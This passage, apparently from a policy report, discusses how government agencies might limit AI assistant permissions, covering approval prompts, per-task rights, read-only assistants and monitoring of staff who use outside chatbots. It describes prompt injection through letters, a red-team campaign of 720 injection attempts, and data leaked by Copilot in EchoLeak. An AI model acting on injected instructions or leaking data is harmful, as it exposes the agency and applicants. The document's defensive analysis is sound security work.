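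A company hired by Anthropic later made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This shows little about the classifier, because the attackers had designed their attacks against an older model and the newer ones resisted almost all of them without the classifier's help. A government office could let such a classifier add actions to the list that people review, but shouldn't let it remove any.

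**Rights for each task.** If the officer asks for a summary to go to her supervisor, software can treat her request as approval for that one email and prompt her only about anything else. This removes many prompts without reducing protection. Someone still has to write the rules that turn requests into rights, and Yan's results suggest it shouldn't be ordinary staff. The software could instead ask her to approve a short plan before the assistant opens any letter. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so they seem to read plans more closely, though they probably reject some plans as a matter of taste.

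An assistant that by default can only search, read and draft needs no approvals for the other 90% of its calls. The officer sends the drafts herself, as she would have to anyway. This is the easiest remedy to set up and assess. But a read-only assistant can still leak data, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, and an officer who sends drafts without reading them is no more of a safeguard than one who clicks "allow" without reading the request.

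One remedy is to give staff an approved tool good enough to use. For messaging, the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department's chief information officer provide controlled software that meets staff needs, train senior officials in particular, and make the process for exceptions clearer. GenAI.mil's almost 1.7 million users suggest that staff will take up an approved chatbot, but the figure doesn't show that they have stopped using others. The remedy is also slow. Butler blames long procurement cycles for much of the shadow AI in government, and the inspector general found that 22 of 48 earlier recommendations on messaging were still open.

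### Better tools and monitoring instead of looser rights

Security officials can accept that staff work around strict systems and still refuse to give an assistant more permissions. An officer who pastes letters into ChatGPT because the agency's assistant writes poor summaries needs a better model. Letting the existing assistant send mail wouldn't persuade her to use it, and it would allow a letter containing a prompt injection to do more damage. Much of what draws staff to public chatbots, such as speed, familiarity and the quality of the answers, has nothing to do with the controls on least privilege (AC-6) or information flow (AC-4).

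The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) recommended that the IRS use its traffic logs to find staff accessing outside AI services and then restrict further access. The IRS agreed. Butler warns that bans tend to push the behaviour out of view, and supports technical blocks only where staff also have an approved tool that meets their needs. The IRS logs partly support her warning, since a block stops the visit but doesn't show whether the employee then used a phone instead.

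A better model can't make up for a missing right when the work requires that right. Suppose an officer answers 40 applicants a day from their files, and the assistant cannot send anything once it has read a letter. She may be tempted to connect an outside agent to her mailbox. The agency should then grant the assistant a narrow right for that task: one file, one recipient taken from the agency's own records, and a person's approval for anything unusual.

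An agency can find such cases by comparing the assistant's refusals with attempts to visit blocked AI sites. If both rise in the same office, the agency should first check what the assistant is refusing there.
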